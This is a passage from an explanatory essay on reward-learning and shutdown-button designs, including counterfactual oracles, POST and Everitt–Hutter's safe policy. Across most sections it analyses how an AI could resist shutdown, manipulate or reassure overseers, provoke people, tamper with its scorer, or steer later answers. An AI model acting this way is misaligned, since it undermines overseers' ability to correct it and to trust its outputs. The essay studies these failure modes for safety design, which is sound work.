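The sum runs over all the complete histories that π₀ could produce in μ. Each contributes the goal it would have led to, weighted by its probability. The right-hand side depends on the environment, the default policy and the original process, but not on the real agent's actions. So η₀ is a fixed rule from environments to goals, as the definition of uninfluenceable requires. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the wristband robot a goal of this kind.

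The method doesn't require people to know at the start which goal they want. If they would spend a year arguing before choosing one, the histories in the sum include that year.

With "never swap" as the default, the repair gives the chess player the goal R_W if the coin lands heads and R_B if it lands tails, whatever the player did beforehand. Swapping is now useless, so the agent has to try to win. This depends on the designers treating the result of the toss as a fact about the environment, with one environment for heads and another for tails. If they instead describe a single environment containing a random toss, the default histories include both results, and the average goal is ½R_W + ½R_B. Since R_B = 1 − R_W, this equals ½ however the game goes, and the agent has no reason to play well or badly. An AI whose goal depends on an election in a world it will never see faces a similar problem.

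An algebraic repair can also make a riggable process unriggable, but it is worse than using the default policy. After each action, it adds a correction to the reward function that restores the expected goal to what it was before. In the paper's example, one action guarantees the goal R, while another leaves it to chance whether the goal is R or R′. If the guaranteed goal is the default, the corrected goals after the second action are 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′. An agent with the goal 1.5R − 0.5R′ gains by doing badly at R′, which nobody intended. The repair also fails to prevent the chess player's swap, because the odds were even to begin with and the correction is therefore zero.

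### A default policy that takes over late

The repair works because π₀ chooses every action, including the first. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens if π₀ takes over partway through, but this is easy to work out from their formula.

Suppose the real agent acts for k steps and produces the partial history hₖ. From then on, the designers imagine that the default policy is in charge. Every history in the sum must now begin with hₖ, so the rule for the goal becomes

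P(R | hₖ, μ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₖ, π₀, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ)

The partial history hₖ contains the actions a₁ to aₖ, which the agent chose. Two agents in the same environment can therefore get different goals if they act differently in the first k steps. Unless the sum is the same whichever first k actions the agent chooses, no fixed rule can assign a single goal to that environment, and the process is influenceable again.

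When the switch-off event comes after step k, this formula applies, with "stay off" as the default policy. The formula doesn't include the event's probability, which fits the earlier finding that a rarer event gives no more protection.

For example, suppose that in the chess game the agent decides about the swap at step 1 and the coin lands at step 2. If "never swap" applies from step 1, the agent can't affect its goal. If it applies only from step 2, a swap made at step 1 is already part of the shared history. Never swapping again doesn't undo it, so the agent gets the reversed goal, just as it did without the repair.

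In the chess game, the late default leaves the process influenceable but unriggable. The persuasion example is worse because the early campaign also makes the process riggable. A late branch point can permit either kind of manipulation, depending on what the AI can do before it.

A late branch point is harmless if the AI spends its first k steps sealed off from everyone who will set the goal and nothing it does in those steps reaches them later, because the sum is then the same for every opening. It is also harmless if the designers fix the AI's behaviour for those steps, for example with a script that it reads out to the committee. The script may well change the members' minds, but the AI didn't choose it, so it is part of the default policy. But a model that developers have trained by rewarding its effects on the target doesn't count as a script, even if they later freeze it.

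### Asking for career advice on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the from-the-start repair in a small simulation of the career example. The agent moves around a four-by-three grid, starting one square east of the father and two squares west of the mother. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The agent learns which career is correct when it first enters a parent's square, and until then it gives each career a weight of one half.

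The *standard* agent uses this process as it stands. The *counterfactual* agent has a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say, and the researchers count this as the correct goal for both agents. They trained both with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent gradually estimates how much reward each action leads to, and ran each setup 1,000 times. These are the rewards of the best policies, scored by the correct goal:

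| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent | What the standard agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | Walks to the mother and back, then takes the money |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 | Asks nobody and takes the money |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 | Asks the father, who is closer |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes directly to the money. The standard agent also knows what she will say, but her answer counts only once the agent hears it, so it wastes four moves asking her.

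When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, banking keeps a weight of one half, so the agent values the money at 5. It earns 4.9 by its own measure, but the money is worthless by the correct measure, so the agent has only incurred the penalty for moving.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable. The standard agent asks the father because that takes fewer moves, and it earns 5.2 by its own measure. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and loses 0.3, so its true average is 2.45. In a fourth setup, where the parents always agree, the two agents behave alike and both earn 5.2.

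The result where both parents say "doctor" is the most convincing, since neither parent would approve of what the standard agent does. The 5.0 against 2.45 result depends more on the choice to score the mother's answer as the correct one. If either parent's answer had counted, the standard agent would have come out slightly ahead.

None of these setups tests a late branch point. The default policy always starts at the first move, and what each parent would say is fixed before the agent moves. The agent can choose which parent to ask, or ask nobody, but it can't change what they would say.

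The same grid can still show, on paper, that one move before the default policy takes over is enough to defeat the repair. Suppose the mother says "doctor" and the father says "banker", a pairing the researchers didn't run separately. If the default policy applies from the first move, the goal is medicine, and the agent can earn 0.9 by going south. If the default takes over after the first move, the agent steps west and the father says "banker". The imagined agent then walks over to the mother as before, but the father's answer has already fixed the goal. The real agent goes back, takes the money and earns 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 by its own measure, but −0.3 by the mother's.

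### Everitt and Hutter's safe policy

A year earlier, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) had turned the same idea into a procedure for an agent that learns from human feedback. Its example is a grid with rocks and diamonds, where the user may or may not want each kind delivered to a goal area. An expert in one corner gives correct feedback about what the user wants, and a fool in another corner approves of everything. An agent that takes all feedback at face value usually does best by visiting the fool and delivering everything it can find.

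Their remedy needs a "safe policy", which the designers might train in a sealed simulation to a reasonable but less than human level of skill. To evaluate a plan, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the states and the feedback that would follow from the plan.
2. It uses the whole record, past and predicted, to estimate what the user wants.
3. It returns to the initial state and predicts what feedback it would have received if the safe policy had acted from there.
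4. It trains a reward model, a program that turns feedback into a reward function, on this imagined feedback.
5. It scores the states from step 1 with the resulting reward function.

In the example, the safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. The agent therefore pursues what the expert would have told it, even if it has visited the fool. This depends on the agent going back to the initial state in step 3. If it went back only to the moment after its visit to the fool, and kept the feedback it had received by then, the training data would include the fool's approval.

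The agent also has to know what people would have said to a policy that never ran. According to Everitt and Hutter, this requires feedback to come from stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. The grid meets this condition easily because the expert gives the same answer to any visitor. The condition is harder to meet with people. If years of living with an AI have changed how they form opinions, their present behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would have said without it. The agent may then have to rely mostly on what it learned about them early on.

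When the condition does hold, the approach avoids a difficulty with agents that infer the user's wishes directly from real feedback. The designers of such an agent have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants, including feedback the agent has corrupted. The reward model in the counterfactual design uses only feedback to the safe policy, and it is reasonable to take that feedback at face value.

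Everitt and Hutter expect counterfactual reasoning to need about as much computation as full Bayesian inference over the user's possible wishes, which is a lot in any large environment. For every plan it considers, the agent has to simulate the plan's consequences, update its beliefs, and then simulate a second history under the safe policy. Everitt and Hutter mention early work on approximating such counterfactual models with neural networks.

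Neither version of the repair protects people from everything the agent might do to them. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent with an incentive to learn what its user would have said might interrogate the user by force. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the 2020 paper, raised a different problem. Suppose the agent's goal is certain from the start, and it is to make the human teacher smile. No action can change that goal, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The definitions cover influence over which goal the agent gets, and they don't restrict what a goal may reward it for doing to people.

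Losing control of a running agent is also hard to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and Hutter note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update to its reward function. If the committee changes its mind in the second year, the agent treats the new decision as evidence of what the members would have decided under the default policy. If it is confident that they would have decided differently under that policy, it carries on as before.

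## Chance events at a shutdown button, after the AI has been at work

People who run an AI usually want to keep some control over it, and the simplest kind is a button that switches it off or gives it a new goal. Such a button can't work if a default policy fixes the AI's goal from the first step. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore describe a second method, the *causal counterfactual*, which lets people's real choice decide the goal but gives the AI no reason to interfere with that choice. In this method, the chance event happens at the button, after people have watched the AI at work, perhaps for years, so the real and counterfactual people share that history.

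### A button that chance can press or block

In Armstrong's original version, a human may press the button at a set time, and pressing it changes the AI's utility function. Very rarely, a quantum event pushes the button down or stops it from going down. The AI's utility function counts only the worlds where one of these events happens. No human controls the button in those worlds, so the AI gains nothing by changing the chance that someone will try to press it.

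Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, works through the incentives in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, using a three-sided die, X, in place of the quantum events. With a tiny probability ε the die shows *a*, and a hidden mechanism blocks the button. With the same probability it shows *b*, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The AI sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. If U_a is its goal when the button stays up and U_b its goal when the button goes down (shutting itself down, say), the AI maximises

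U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b

Each bracket is 1 if the die shows that result and 0 otherwise, and q is a weight that the designers choose. With q at one half, the AI works towards the average of the two goals until the set time, then looks at the button and pursues the matching goal. Before that time, it tends to gather resources and postpone big decisions, because it will soon know more about what it is supposed to do.

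People still have control, because the AI can't tell whether a human or the mechanism pressed the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general version replaces the die with two events that the AI can't affect, Y₁ and Y₀. Whatever the AI does, Y₁ must be no more probable than a press, and Y₀ no more probable than no press. The AI gets the reward R₁ if Y₁ happens and R₀ if Y₀ happens. Once a press is certain, Y₀ has probability zero, so R₀ no longer matters and the AI maximises R₁.

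The random human ID check allows this method to be used on the wristband robot. At the bar, the robot gains a point for serving a checked guest who has valid ID and loses a point for serving a checked guest without it. Serving unchecked guests doesn't affect the score, but the robot seldom knows which guests those are. The new scoring corrects the robot's behaviour just as the default policy did.

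The guests are an easy case because nothing the robot does at the door can change their ages. At a shutdown button, the die determines which goal applies, and the AI can't influence that. But how people behave afterwards depends on what they think of the AI, which the AI has been shaping since it started.

Armstrong objected to his own design on the grounds that people who press a button and see nothing happen will try to stop the AI some other way. Their resistance makes U_a harder for the AI to achieve, and it happens in exactly the worlds that the AI's utility function counts. Taylor, who credits the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, concludes that the AI would prefer a policy that prevents the resistance, for example by manipulating people psychologically.

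Suppose the AI scores 10 by U_a if nobody tries to stop it, and 2 if people try the button, find it blocked and fight on. If there is a 40% chance that they will try, the AI's expected score in the worlds where the die blocks the button is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If reassuring people beforehand lowers its score by 0.5 but cuts that chance to 10%, its expected score there rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = 8.7. As with early persuasion, making the chance event rarer doesn't weaken the AI's motive to reassure people.

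In the worlds where the button goes down by itself, the AI may have the opposite motive. People who wanted the AI to keep working might try to restart it, which would interfere with U_b, so the AI gains if they already want it off. Making people accept whatever the button does would help the AI in both cases, but that is a bad attitude for an AI to encourage in the people meant to supervise it.

Designers could tell people in advance not to resist if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal definition seems to exclude the problem, because it requires R₀ to be statistically independent of Y₀. If people fight an AI whose button has failed, how well it does by R₀ depends on whether the button failed, so the condition doesn't hold and their results don't cover the case. A designer also has no obvious way to make people react to a broken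 button as if it had worked.

Counting only the rare worlds also makes the AI misjudge how likely a press is. Even if someone is reaching for the button, an AI with q at one half will treat a press as an even chance, because the person's hand makes no difference in the worlds it counts. It would accept a bet at slightly better than even odds that the button will stay up, and would nearly always lose.

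### Cancelling the expected effect of each action

Another approach, which Armstrong calls the *evidential counterfactual*, drops the die and adjusts the utilities so that the AI treats the chance of a press as fixed. It is vulnerable to the kind of lottery objection that Armstrong's 2010 scheme avoided by comparing only worlds with the same history. If the AI arranges for the button to stay up only when it wins a lottery, and worlds where the button stays up still get half the weight, the AI plans as if it had an even chance of winning.

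Neither approach separates an AI that finds out what people intend from one that changes their intentions. Armstrong's replacement tries to do this by correcting the AI's beliefs about its goal. Let P(R | h) be the probability, after a history h, that people will give it the goal R. An action is *biased* if the AI can expect it to move this probability in a particular direction. The AI also keeps a corrected probability, P′, which starts out equal to P. For each action, it works out the bias

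B = P′(R | hₜ) − E[P(R | hₜ₊₁)]

where E is the average over what it might observe after the action. It then adds B to the probability it actually arrives at.

Suppose "carry on" and "shut down" begin at even odds, and the AI expects that giving a speech would raise the probability of "carry on" to 0.8. B is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If a poll after the speech puts the probability at either 0.9 or 0.7, the AI adds B to get 0.6 or 0.4. It still learns from the poll, but the speech hasn't shifted its goal on average.

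People may also announce a firm decision, which sends the probability of "carry on" to 1 or 0, and subtracting 0.3 from 0 would give a negative probability. In such cases Armstrong has the AI choose the nearest permissible values that keep the average right. Here, that means a weight of 0.625 on "carry on" if people choose it, and 0 if they choose "shut down". (A simpler variant always adds B in full, and produces the odd negative weights of the algebraic repair for riggable processes.)

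This correction solves the lottery problem. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and arranges for people to say "carry on" only if it wins. If it wins, its goal is to carry on. If it loses, the corrected weight on carrying on is still about 0.4999995, so the average weight stays at one half. The AI assigns winning only its true probability, and its other bets are accurate too.

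Armstrong admits that the corrections can accumulate until the AI's goal is no longer the one people are asking for. In mitigation, he argues that an AI usually does better when people agree with its goal, which gives it a reason to avoid biasing them. He adds that if it eventually manipulates them into agreeing, it is only undoing, on average, the effect of its earlier manipulation. But even if the effects cancel out on average, that doesn't restore the original opinions of people who were manipulated twice.

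The correction seems to have a worse consequence for a shutdown button. Suppose the AI does something that it expects to alarm people, and this raises the probability of "shut down" from 0.5 to 0.8. By the same arithmetic, when people order a shutdown, the AI gives shutting down a weight of only 0.625 and carrying on a weight of 0.375. It discounts the order because it foresaw that its own conduct would provoke it. But an AI's conduct is often the best reason people have for switching it off, and a correction for bias treats justified alarm the same way as the effects of a misleading speech.

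### A coin that sets people's wishes

In 2021 a contributor to LessWrong proposed applying the counterfactual to people's wishes instead of to the button. The AI would maximise

U = B_s + V_f

B means that someone presses the button and the AI promptly shuts down, and V is the AI's ordinary goal. The subscript *s* refers to an imagined world where someone wants to press the button, and *f* to one where nobody does. The designers impose these wishes by changing the part of the AI's world model that predicts what people do. The AI then behaves as if a coin flip had decided whether it should stop and people's wishes revealed the result.

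This way, nobody finds the button blocked, because in the *s* world people want to press it and it works, and in the *f* world nobody tries. The AI also has no reason to persuade anyone, since its actions don't affect whether people want to press the button in either world. It does have a reason to watch people closely for signs of what they want, and the proposer accepted that this could become invasive.

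Nate Soares first asked why the AI would respect a wish to stop it that its own behaviour had caused, when it has a reason to care only about wishes that the coin imposed. The proposer replied that training would include whatever the AI had done to turn people against it, and would then also impose the wish to stop it. If people already want to press the button, imposing the same wish changes nothing, so the AI should learn to let them.

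That answer depends on when the wish takes effect. If the coin fixes people's wishes from the start, the AI can find out how it landed by doing something alarming and seeing whether people react normally. The proposer agreed that the AI would have a strong incentive to find this out, but explained that in training the change to *s* would sometimes come partway through, so early signs wouldn't be conclusive.

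Soares restated the revised scheme with two coins. The first sets people's wishes at the start. The second lands at an unknown later time, controls their wishes from then on, and determines which half of the utility function counts. He supposed that the time until the second coin lands has a half-life of one year. In the first few days, the AI has a strong incentive not to let people shut it down, because the second coin may still come up in favour of V, and the AI can't pursue V once it is off. After twenty years, the second coin has almost certainly landed, and people's wishes are good evidence of the result.

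On day three, the chance that the second coin has landed is only about 0.6%. If people ask for a shutdown then, the AI's confidence that it should stop rises from 50% to about 50.3%. If they ask after twenty years, its doubt falls below one in a million. So the AI has most reason to respect the wishes of the people who have lived with it longest, while early requests, made when a mistake might still be easy to correct, barely change its confidence.

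The proposal could omit the first coin toss and leave people's wishes alone until the second coin lands. Soares thought the AI would then gain by continuing to test whether people still reacted to its actions, and by avoiding shutdown until they stopped. The AI knows whose wishes count if it knows when the branch point occurs. Otherwise it has to estimate the time, and it can improve the estimate by provoking people.

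The proposer then suggested that *s* should cover every course of events in which someone wants to press the button at some point, and *f* only the one in which nobody ever does. Soares expected the AI to keep provoking people, since the sooner they show that they want to press the button, the sooner the uncertainty is resolved. The proposer replied that people who want to press the button will do so if they can reach it, and that frightening them might make them hide their intentions, so the AI would do better to keep the button as accessible as possible. But the proposer granted that some psychological manipulation might make people act sooner, and didn't expect the design to be free of such problems.

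Soares also doubted that training could produce an AI with the intended beliefs. A capable AI would learn that the world follows ordinary physics except for a strange force acting on people's wishes. Once it met real people, whose wishes do depend on what it does, it would face a situation its training had never covered. It might realise that it could influence which goal applied, which would restore its incentive to manipulate people. The proposer thought a neural network could simply learn an exception for people's wishes about shutdown, but conceded that they had underestimated the argument and explained the timing badly.

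Soares ended up with one idea he thought worth keeping, which is that an AI sees no benefit in deceiving people about its purposes if it treats their desire to shut it down as random and independent of its own behaviour. He was still uncomfortable that the AI has to act on a falsehood. Anyone could win money from it by betting that people will want it off as soon as it starts to behave alarmingly. Taylor found much the same weakness in the version with the die.

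In a follow-up, *information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, the proposer still defends the scheme for a stop button but accepts that Soares's argument is a strong challenge to any wider use. A stop button needs only one bit of information, and the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to, before it has gathered much evidence that people are reacting to it. In a wider use, such as planning the food for a meetup, the AI has to keep responding to what people say.

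In training, a random draw picks a food, people spontaneously say they want it, and the AI earns its reward by providing it. The AI learns to treat their statements as evidence of a fixed inner preference. After deployment, it suggests a dish and someone immediately objects on ethical grounds. One objection could be a coincidence, but after several the AI has good evidence that people are responding to its suggestions. Their objections are then not evidence about the random draw, so the AI has no reason to respect them.

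Training would do little to prevent this. Some training runs will contain objections that follow a suggestion by chance, and an AI that ignored those would lose reward. But runs with many such coincidences are extremely rare. If the chance of each were one in ten, five in a row would occur once in 100,000 tries, so an AI that stopped listening after the fifth would lose almost no reward in training.

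One possible repair is to make the imagined people more realistic by predicting how people would really react to the AI's policy, then altering those reactions just enough that people do, or don't, try to stop it. But the imagined people's behaviour would then depend on the AI's policy, so the AI could shape their behaviour through its choice of policy. To prevent that, the AI would have to be *myopic*, meaning that it optimises its actions while treating the imagined people as fixed, even though they change whenever its policy does. The proposer worries that this optimisation could make the policy worse at each step, or cycle without settling.

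A later version imposes wishes only after conditioning on whether people actually do or don't want to stop the AI, which keeps the imagined worlds closer to the real one. But if the AI does something flagrantly unsafe, worlds where nobody wants to stop it must be very strange. The best example the proposer could think of was a black hole swallowing the Earth. The AI would avoid unsafe acts in order to avoid such worlds. The proposer regarded this as a flaw, because the behaviour is right but the reason for it has nothing to do with safety.

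### Leaving the button or the shutdown time out of the calculation

Taylor also helped to formalise an idea of Chris Olah's that needs no chance event. The AI pursues its goal but ignores any effect its actions have through one chosen channel, such as the button. It treats the probability of a press as fixed when it compares policies, and a policy is acceptable if it is the best one given the probability that it actually produces. The AI may well affect whether people press the button, but this effect never counts in a policy's favour.

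A simple example from the discussion of this idea shows what else the AI ignores. A fair coin lands, the AI makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth α if the press happens, a staple is worth β if it doesn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The AI sees the coin, so it should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails. But the calculation sets the button by fiat, which cuts its link with the coin, and the AI maximises

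½(α × P(paperclip) + β × P(staple))

If α is 3 and β is 2, the AI always makes paperclips and gets 1.5 on average, although it would have gotten 2.5 by following the coin.

One reader thought this was the intended behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. The reply was that people want more from a shutdown design. Ideally, an AI that sees its operators preparing to shut it down should take this as a sign that its goal is wrong and start limiting the damage. Under Taylor's objective, the AI gets no usable information from their preparations.

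In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent might prefer making more paperclips to making fewer before a shutdown on Tuesday, but it has no preference between any life that ends on Tuesday and any life that ends on Friday. If the agent also meets some further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It then behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die.

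In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow shutdown or resist it, and resisting uses up one paperclip's worth of resources:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip | 3 paperclips | 10% |
| Resist | 0 paperclips | 2 paperclips | 90% |

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. A POST-agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it.

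The designers don't have to specify what people would want in some other world, so there are no counterfactual humans for the agent to shape. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to satisfy POST, and report that the method worked well for these agents. But an agent that satisfies POST is reckless about provoking a shutdown. In another example, it can earn a user one dollar honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal two dollars, with a 99% chance. Either way, it earns another hundred dollars if it is still running afterwards. It steals, because stealing earns one dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft.

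A commenter on Thornley's proposal raised a problem that retraining may not catch. If an agent expects people to oppose its plans by means other than shutdown, it may take countermeasures early and conceal them to save resources. These countermeasures could look a lot like resisting shutdown. Thornley replied that concealment helps the agent only if people who discovered the plan would fight it without shutting the agent down, and that they would probably just shut the agent down, since it doesn't resist shutdown.

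This reply is fairly convincing for openly hostile plans, but less so for persuasion, which people may not recognise as a reason to shut anything down. Suppose winning over a committee uses up half a point and makes its members more helpful, adding two points no matter when the shutdown comes. A POST-agent then gains a net point and a half at every shutdown time, so it has the same reason that an agent that cares about staying on has to start persuading them early.

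## Answers erased at random, one question after another

A shutdown button usually depends on a single chance event, and by the time it happens people may have lived with the AI for years. An *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions, can have a new chance event for every answer. The event happens after the oracle produces an answer and before anyone reads it, so that answer can't have influenced anyone in the off-branch, where it is erased, though earlier answers that people read still can.

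### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong first suggested this in a short forum post about an AI that predicts tennis matches. If the AI gains from being right, it may announce something that changes the result, for example by unnerving one of the players. Benja Fallenstein had proposed making the AI reason like an imaginary agent on the moon, which couldn't affect the match. Armstrong proposed a solution he thought was simpler, in which every message passes through a randomised scrubber that has a tiny chance of erasing it. The AI maximises its expected accuracy given that the scrubber erased the message, though people read nearly every message.

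Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the scrubber into a full design, the *counterfactual oracle*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. The design works like this:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
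2. A random device determines whether an erasure, E, occurs.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle has already received its zero by the time they read it. In symbols, the reward is

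R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle gets its best average score by reporting the value it really expects. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. The design requires that

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o

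In other words, once the scrubber has erased an answer, it makes no difference to the outcome what the answer was.

The drawback is that the answer describes a world where nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Investors and customers respond to a public forecast, so the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. If a company would have earned 6, the network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An ordinary predictor trained on published forecasts would settle on 10.5, which comes true because people believe it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

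The scoring system also limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, they have to test it whenever the answer is erased, because otherwise the oracle has no incentive to answer correctly. If the oracle learns only from erasures, and one answer in a thousand is erased, it needs ten million questions to collect ten thousand training examples.

### What earlier answers leave behind

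Armstrong later adapted the design to an oracle that makes a long series of predictions. Write pₙ for the nth prediction, xₙ for what the oracle then observes, and hₙ₋₁ for the history up to that point, which includes all its earlier predictions and observations. When an erasure occurs, the oracle receives a special signal, e. The condition becomes

P(xₙ | hₙ₋₁, e, pₙ) = P(xₙ | hₙ₋₁, e, p′ₙ)

for any two predictions pₙ and p′ₙ. The erasure removes the effect of pₙ, but the history still contains p₁ to pₙ₋₁, and people read nearly all of those. If the scrubber erases 1% of answers, then by the thousandth question the people in the off-branch have read about 990 of them. The oracle is predicting what would happen if people didn't see this one answer, which is very different from what would happen if they had never had an oracle.

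There is some evidence that a series of predictions can change people. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two in five consecutive rounds. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two for the others, whatever they did. These arbitrary predictions tended to become self-fulfilling, even though participants had seen them fail. But choosing boxes is very different from choosing an AI's goals, and the evidence on real forecasts is weaker. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, notes that published forecasts can influence markets but that existing evaluations haven't yet established such effects.

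An oracle can exploit its earlier answers if it cares about its total score. Suppose a committee will choose between irrigation and flood defences on Friday. On Monday it asks the oracle for the probability of a drought, and on Tuesday it asks how likely it is to choose irrigation. The honest answer on Monday is 0.6, which would leave the members evenly split. If the oracle says 0.7, an emergency rule applies, and they will choose irrigation with probability 0.95. The oracle wants to minimise its squared error, counting only erased answers:

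| Monday's answer | Expected error on Monday's question | Expected error on Tuesday's question, if people read Monday's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (exaggerated) | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

The oracle loses 0.01 on Monday's question by exaggerating, but gains about 0.2 on Tuesday's. Erasing Tuesday's answer doesn't prevent this, because the committee has already read Monday's.

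Rarer erasures don't help either, for the same reason that a rarer switch-off event doesn't. If the erasures are independent, exaggerating is worthwhile unless the scrubber erases more than about 95% of answers.

Erasure stops an answer from improving its own score, but not the scores of later answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to make the reward *episodic*. Each question is a separate episode, and the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current one. Exaggerating Monday's answer would now lose the oracle 0.01 and gain it nothing, so it answers 0.6. On Tuesday, it predicts what a committee that has read 0.6 will do.

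Even then, honest answers change people. If a forecast of 0.6 had been enough to trigger the emergency rule, the committee would still have shifted towards irrigation, and Tuesday's off-branch would have included that shift. This side-effect influence can build up over hundreds of questions, even if the oracle never has a reason to steer it.

### Whether an oracle will care about only one question

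Readers challenged the episodic reward in the discussion of *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the design. One imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same harmful message, K. This reader argued that the user, Alice, would eventually read K however often the scrubber erased it, and the oracle would get its maximum reward. Armstrong replied that an episodic oracle does not optimize for the long term, and that if Alice is going to read K, the episode ends before she reads it.

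The reader asked whether this just assumed that the AI would "play nice", since the design wouldn't stop many other dangerous oracles. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward, so they can make that reward episodic, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. That answers the question for an agent that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

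Another reader thought that an oracle might misbehave even with the right reward. It could reason that if it answers K, earlier oracles in the same position probably did too, so one of them may already be free and about to release it before it shuts down. Answering K wouldn't cause its release but would be evidence that release was coming. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would ignore that evidence, so the design seems to need that kind of agent as well as the right reward.

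Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design as a form of *supervised learning*, an ordinary machine learning method in which a system produces an output, a program compares it with a correct answer, and the system adjusts itself to reduce the difference. In this framing, an erasure means that the system has selected the current episode for training, and people produce the correct answer without seeing the oracle's output. In all other episodes, people read the output and the oracle learns nothing from the result.

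Christiano had described much the same scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The random selection comes after the system has produced its output, so the system can't distinguish training cases from other cases in advance. A system that behaves well in training should therefore also behave well in use. But good predictions in training and use don't show whether the oracle is also optimizing for later questions.

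Wei Dai listed this among the problems the design leaves unsolved, and commenters disagreed about how serious it was. One of them, Ofer, described a training method that replaces a model's parameters with random ones whenever the model fails a question and keeps them when it succeeds. A model that fails one question in ten lasts about ten questions, but if it can make later questions easier, so that it fails only one in a hundred, it lasts about a hundred. After a long run, the method will probably have produced a model that influences the future, even though each update depends on only one episode.

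Most AI developers use gradient descent instead, which adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error on the current question. Wei Dai argued that this should push a model away from giving up accuracy now for easier questions later, and Ofer agreed. Christiano added that most algorithms in use roughly converge to maximising the reward within each episode. But Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought it quite plausible that training would still produce models with longer-term aims, because such models might be simpler or easier to find. In the real world, where one episode affects the next, a model might naturally keep planning past the end of an episode.

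In the committee example, gradient descent would correct an oracle that answered 0.7, because 0.7 is less accurate than 0.6. But there would be no loss of accuracy to correct if the oracle answered 0.6 and then chose, from two equally accurate explanations, the one that made the committee easier to predict. So the argument from gradient descent is fairly good against steering that makes the current answer worse, but weak against steering that doesn't.

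Alex Turner raised a different objection, that the program scoring the oracle is also a physical system. A capable oracle might tamper with it, or change the correct answer to match its prediction. Wei Dai came to accept that training would have to produce a rather unnatural agent that minimises its error while acting as if it couldn't affect the correct answer, even if it could.

Developers can also select for long-term influence without meaning to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition as one way a predictor could come to steer outcomes. If customers keep whichever oracle has the best record over a year, they favour oracles that make the year easier to predict, much as Ofer's method does. This would happen even if customers compared only erased answers, since people read the answers given between the erased ones.

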